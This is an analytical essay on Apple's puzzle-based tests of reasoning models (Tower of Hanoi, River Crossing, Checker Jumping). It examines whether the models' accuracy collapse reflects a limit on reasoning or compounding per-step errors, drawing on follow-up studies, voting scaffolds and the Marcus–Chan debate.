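Khan and colleagues present this as a highly complex task, but the ferrying method solves it in 37 crossings. A full search is also feasible if the program tracks only how many actors and agents are on each bank, not which ones. Efimova's analysis implies only 122 such legal positions for 20 pairs, and a solver can fill in the names afterwards. Khan and colleagues' evidence is also thin, since it comes from three ChatGPT conversations rather than repeated trials.

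The right kind of answer depends on what the test is for. A correct list of moves written without tools is evidence that a model can apply the rules many times in a row. Apple set out to measure that ability, so banning programs was legitimate. A working program is evidence that the model can state a method, and it is stronger evidence when the model has to turn unfamiliar rules into code than when it can recall a textbook function. When the model also runs the program, success shows what the model and the computer can do together. That is a fair test for anyone who just wants the puzzle solved, but the computer does the searching and tracks the positions, both of which went wrong in Claude's two-pair attempt.

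## Do the failures show a limit on reasoning?

In Apple's tests, one illegal move failed the whole attempt, so even a model that rarely makes a mistake will fail most attempts once the solution is long enough. The accuracy collapse could therefore come from a small chance of error at each move adding up over long solutions, without the model getting worse at individual moves.

### How small errors add up

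Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, whatever happened before. It then completes a solution of M moves with probability p^M. If it solves half of its eight-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles, p^255 = 0.5 and p is about 0.9973, which means a per-step error rate of about 0.27 percent. Keeping that rate fixed gives these success rates at other sizes:

| Disks | Moves | Predicted success |
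|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 71% |
| 8 | 255 | 50% |
| 9 | 511 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 1 in 68,000 |

The success rate appears to collapse when plotted against the number of disks, even though the model is equally reliable at every move. Each extra disk about doubles the number of moves, so the success rate at each size is roughly the square of the rate at the previous size.

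Utsho and colleagues, who tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle, use the same formula. They propose that accuracy should decline gradually as puzzles grow if a model is genuinely reasoning, and that an abrupt drop points to pattern matching. But under their own formula, accuracy also drops abruptly for a solver that follows the right method and makes occasional mistakes, which undermines this test.

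Apple's results only partly fit a steady error rate per move. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 percent of its eight-disk puzzles. At a steady rate, it would solve about 3 percent with nine disks, which is where Shojaee and colleagues place its collapse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores fell faster than a steady rate predicts. It solved just under 80 percent of seven-disk puzzles and should have solved a little over 60 percent with eight disks. It almost never did, so its error rate must have risen with the size of the puzzle.

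The short puzzles fit even worse. A model with p = 0.9973 would solve River Crossing with three pairs (11 moves) 97 percent of the time, and Checker Jumping with four checkers of each color (24 moves) 94 percent of the time. The models Apple tested collapsed at both. A model would have to get about one move in four wrong for its success rate on 11 moves to fall below 4 percent. These moves were evidently much harder for the models than moves in the Tower of Hanoi, and solution length doesn't explain the difference.

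Apple's researchers also tested whether chance caused the failures, since a long list gives a model more opportunities to pick a bad token at random. They reran R1 at temperature zero, so it always chose the most probable token, and it did slightly worse. It collapsed at eight disks instead of nine in the Tower of Hanoi, and at four blocks in Blocks World, where it had scored 44.1 percent with random sampling.

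The temperature-zero run is good evidence that unlucky token choices did not cause the collapse. It does not rule out accumulated errors, since the most probable token can itself be wrong, and a longer solution has more places for that to happen. The run also amounts to only about one attempt at each puzzle size, because at temperature zero a model gives the same or nearly the same reply each time it gets the same prompt. R1 failed even on the four-block puzzle, which takes only seven moves, and this suggests that the setting harmed its performance in some other way.

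Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a more detailed account of accumulated errors. Transformers are the type of neural network behind most language models, and they use a mechanism called attention to weigh earlier tokens when producing the next one. Raju and Netrapalli propose that models give a little weight to irrelevant tokens, and that these small errors build up over a long text until a wrong token wins. They found that a constant, independent error rate did not fit their data well. Their own formula for accuracy is

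a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where c is the length of the task, r is a noise rate and q is roughly the number of ways in which a token can plausibly go wrong. Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete version. With q = 4, for example, the formula reduces to a = 1 − (1 + y)e^(−y), where y = 2/(rc²). Accuracy then stays near 100 percent for short tasks and falls steeply afterwards. A model that scored 80 percent at seven disks would score about 17 percent at eight, compared with 64 percent under a constant error rate. Raju and Netrapalli did not test Claude, but errors of this kind could produce a drop much more like the one Apple saw.

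### When the model already has the method

Apple's best argument for a limit on reasoning comes from a test that tried to separate finding a method from carrying it out. Shojaee and colleagues added pseudocode, an outline of a program, to the prompts for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. They expected this to help, because finding a solution should take more work than following one. Accuracy did not improve, and it collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as before.

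One reply is that the models had already learned the Tower of Hanoi algorithm, so the pseudocode gave them no new information. Apple's researchers added the Checker Jumping test in November to answer this objection, but the pseudocode for the two puzzles works differently. Following the Tower of Hanoi pseudocode literally produces every move in order, with no choices to make.

The Checker Jumping pseudocode is a backtracking search. It tries each possible slide and jump along the row, and the solver has to back up after a dead end. Take two checkers of each color, arranged R R _ B B. Working from the left, the first legal move gives R _ R B B and the next gives _ R R B B. No checker can move now, so the solver has to undo the last move and try another. With more checkers, there are more dead ends to find and undo. The models therefore still had to search for a solution in Checker Jumping.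 Shojaee and colleagues write that the models only needed to execute the prescribed steps, but that is true only of the Tower of Hanoi.

Raju and Netrapalli ran a cleaner version of the Tower of Hanoi test. They labeled ten disks in a random order, so that a memorized solution would not help, and asked for only the first c moves. They also gave the models a rule for choosing which disk to move, which is to write the move number in binary and find the last 1. Move 12, for instance, is 1100, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1 all became less accurate as c grew, even though they had the rule.

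Raju and Netrapalli's formula fits the results, and they take this as evidence that the models fail because errors accumulate rather than because reasoning breaks down. The fit alone is weak support because a formula with two adjustable numbers can match many falling curves. Their multiplication experiment is more persuasive. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials, which labels each digit and should make it easier for the model to attend to the right one. Flash then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

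Their formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It worked when they made the model follow one prescribed method, so they suspect that Pro had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. This is close to Apple's complaint that models apply a method inconsistently across problem sizes, and accumulated noise doesn't explain that inconsistency.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models on a task that required no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even the best of the smaller models in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more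 than half of its runs by the fifteenth turn.

The models also became less accurate from turn to turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the model made. This also happened with very large models, but not with the Qwen3 reasoning models, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning traces did not refer back to those answers.

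This effect is therefore a poor explanation for Apple's results. Apple's main claim was about reasoning models, and its simulator stopped at the first illegal move, which no earlier illegal move in the answer could have caused. Mistakes in the reasoning trace might still have misled the model, but Sinha and colleagues did not test that.

Their measurements of single replies are more relevant. They looked for the largest number of words a model could add up in one reply with at least 80 percent accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four steps without written reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. These figures don't translate into Tower of Hanoi moves, because adding numbers is easier to get right than moving disks: the order doesn't matter and no step can be illegal. But they show that models with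 the same plan can differ greatly in how long they can follow it.

Sinha and colleagues also show that small gains in accuracy per step let a model complete much longer tasks. If a model's success rate per step is a constant p, it has an even chance of completing about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without an error. That comes to 69 steps at 99 percent and 693 at 99.9 percent. If execution is the problem, the puzzle size at which a model collapses reflects its current error rate, and a slightly more reliable model will complete many more steps before it collapses.

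### How much of the work the scaffolding did

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning. In each request, they gave it the current position, the previous move and a strategy, and asked for one move and the resulting position.

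Their program collected answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of any other. It threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to be wrong. If a model makes one error in 1,000 moves and its errors are independent, taking a single answer per move gives it practically no chance of getting a million moves right. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to about 35 percent, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9 percent.

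The scaffolding, meaning the software and instructions built around a model, handled much of the task. The researchers supplied the strategy and decided how to divide the task. Their program passed the position from one request to the next, counted the votes and discarded suspicious answers. The model only had to apply a stated rule to one position and update it. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they designed the test to isolate execution from insight. They also report that models often suggest the same strategy when they aren't given one, though the experiment did not depend on that.

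Their success shows that the model's errors on single moves were rare and random enough that voting could remove them. It doesn't show whether a model could plan a solution or keep track of a thousand moves in one reply, as Apple's test required.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that voting works less well on Checker Jumping. Both work at the Swiss university EPFL, and the paper also lists Apple as an affiliation. They gave models an actual procedure for solving the puzzle, including rules for avoiding dead ends, and did not allow tools. They also asked for one move at a time, along with the resulting position. In the Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8 percent on any step, with up to 12 disks. In Checker Jumping, it made almost no errors on most steps, but with 12 or more checkers of each color it was wrong more than half the time on a few of them. When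 most answers to a step contain the same mistake, adding more votes does not correct it.

The mistakes were clerical. The models usually chose a good move but miscounted when they wrote out the new row, dropping an R from a long run of Rs or adding an extra B. Different models made errors at different steps, which suggests that the puzzle's logic did not make those steps hard.

Pushkin and Abbé got past many of these steps by having the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed, then combining predictions from neighboring positions. With this method, o4-mini solved 76 percent of its puzzles with 13 checkers of each color, which take 195 moves. GPT-5.2, at its low reasoning setting, solved all of its puzzles with 15 of each color. The method used many tokens, about 7 million per solution for o4-mini with 13 checkers of each color.

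The miscounting can't explain Apple's Checker Jumping results, though. The models Apple tested already failed with four checkers of each color, where there are no long runs to miscount, and they had to list only moves, not positions. The later models did much better, but they had a usable recipe, were asked for one move at a time and had extra checking, so their results can't show which of these the earlier models lacked.

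### What Marcus and Chan conclude

Gary Marcus argues that the failures count against language models whatever causes them. The Tower of Hanoi has a known algorithm, and ordinary software can run it perfectly at any length. In his view, a model that can state the algorithm but can't follow it for the 255 moves that eight disks require has not shown that it can reason generally. He accepts that many people would also make mistakes with eight disks, but he expects a general artificial intelligence to combine human flexibility with a computer's reliability. If a model succeeds by writing a program, he counts that in favor of hybrid systems, which pair neural networks with conventional, rule-based software.

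The million-move solution supports the last point. A small model succeeded because a conventional program kept track of the position, enforced the format and counted the votes. But the results on execution weaken the inference from unreliability to a lack of general reasoning. GPT-5 followed a plan about five times as long as the one Claude 4 Sonnet could follow, without an outside program checking its steps. Anyone who takes the collapse at eight disks as a sign of a missing ability has to explain why the point of failure varies so much between models.

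METR researcher Lawrence Chan objects to drawing conclusions about reasoning in general from puzzle results. People have claimed for some 60 years that neural networks face fundamental limits, and Chan thinks Apple's study follows a familiar pattern. Researchers choose a small artificial problem, make it bigger until current networks fail, and infer that the networks lack something essential. But people also make mistakes in long, exact procedures, and nobody concludes that they can't reason. Chan thinks reasoning comes in degrees, and that failing to write out hundreds of moves is weak evidence of what other problems a model can solve.

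The comparison with human limits is strongest for the Tower of Hanoi, because most people could not write out 1,023 moves without a mistake. It is weakest for River Crossing with three pairs. A patient person with a pencil can work out the 11 crossings, so the comparison doesn't excuse Claude's failure on that puzzle.

Marcus and Chan mostly accept the same results but differ over what makes reasoning general. Marcus thinks a reasoner should be able to apply a method it knows to a case of any size. Chan cares more about how many different kinds of problem a system can handle. Apple's experiments tested the first ability much more directly than the second.

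### Newer models

Utsho and colleagues provide the broadest results for newer models. They divided each kind of puzzle into difficulty levels, so level 4 in the Tower of Hanoi does not mean four disks. All six models solved the first two levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided collapse at level 4. In Checker Jumping, some models collapsed at level 2, and GPT-5 Pro avoided collapse through the most levels.

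No model did best on every puzzle. GPT-5 Pro had a perfect record up to level 6 on Boolean satisfiability, a logic problem in which a set of conditions must all be made true at once. Only Gemini 3 Pro solved level 4 of a two-jug water-measuring puzzle, and only DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 6 of Rubik's Cube. Comparing different puzzles tests generality better than making one puzzle longer, and Utsho and colleagues conclude that skill at one kind does not carry over to others. But they also count a reply as a collapse if the model doesn't produce a complete, readable solution within its token budget. Some of the collapses may therefore reflect length or formatting, the same problem that critics raised about Apple's study.

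Nobody seems to have published a test of how the strongest models of late 2026 do on Apple's puzzles without tools, so it isn't publicly known how many Tower of Hanoi disks they could handle in a single reply.

Research mathematics provides a different kind of evidence about the "fundamental barriers" that Apple's paper suggests. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from Harmonic, together solved problem 728 on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem asks when one product of factorials divides another. AI systems have since settled much better-known problems. These results are strong evidence against a general barrier anywhere near the level of an eight-disk puzzle, because finding a new proof requires working out a method that nobody has supplied.

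AI proofs of new theorems don't change Apple's measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still failed at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, and a system that can prove a new theorem might still lose its place in the 1,023 moves needed for ten. Aristotle can also find its mistakes and try again because it writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step, while the models Apple tested had no such check.
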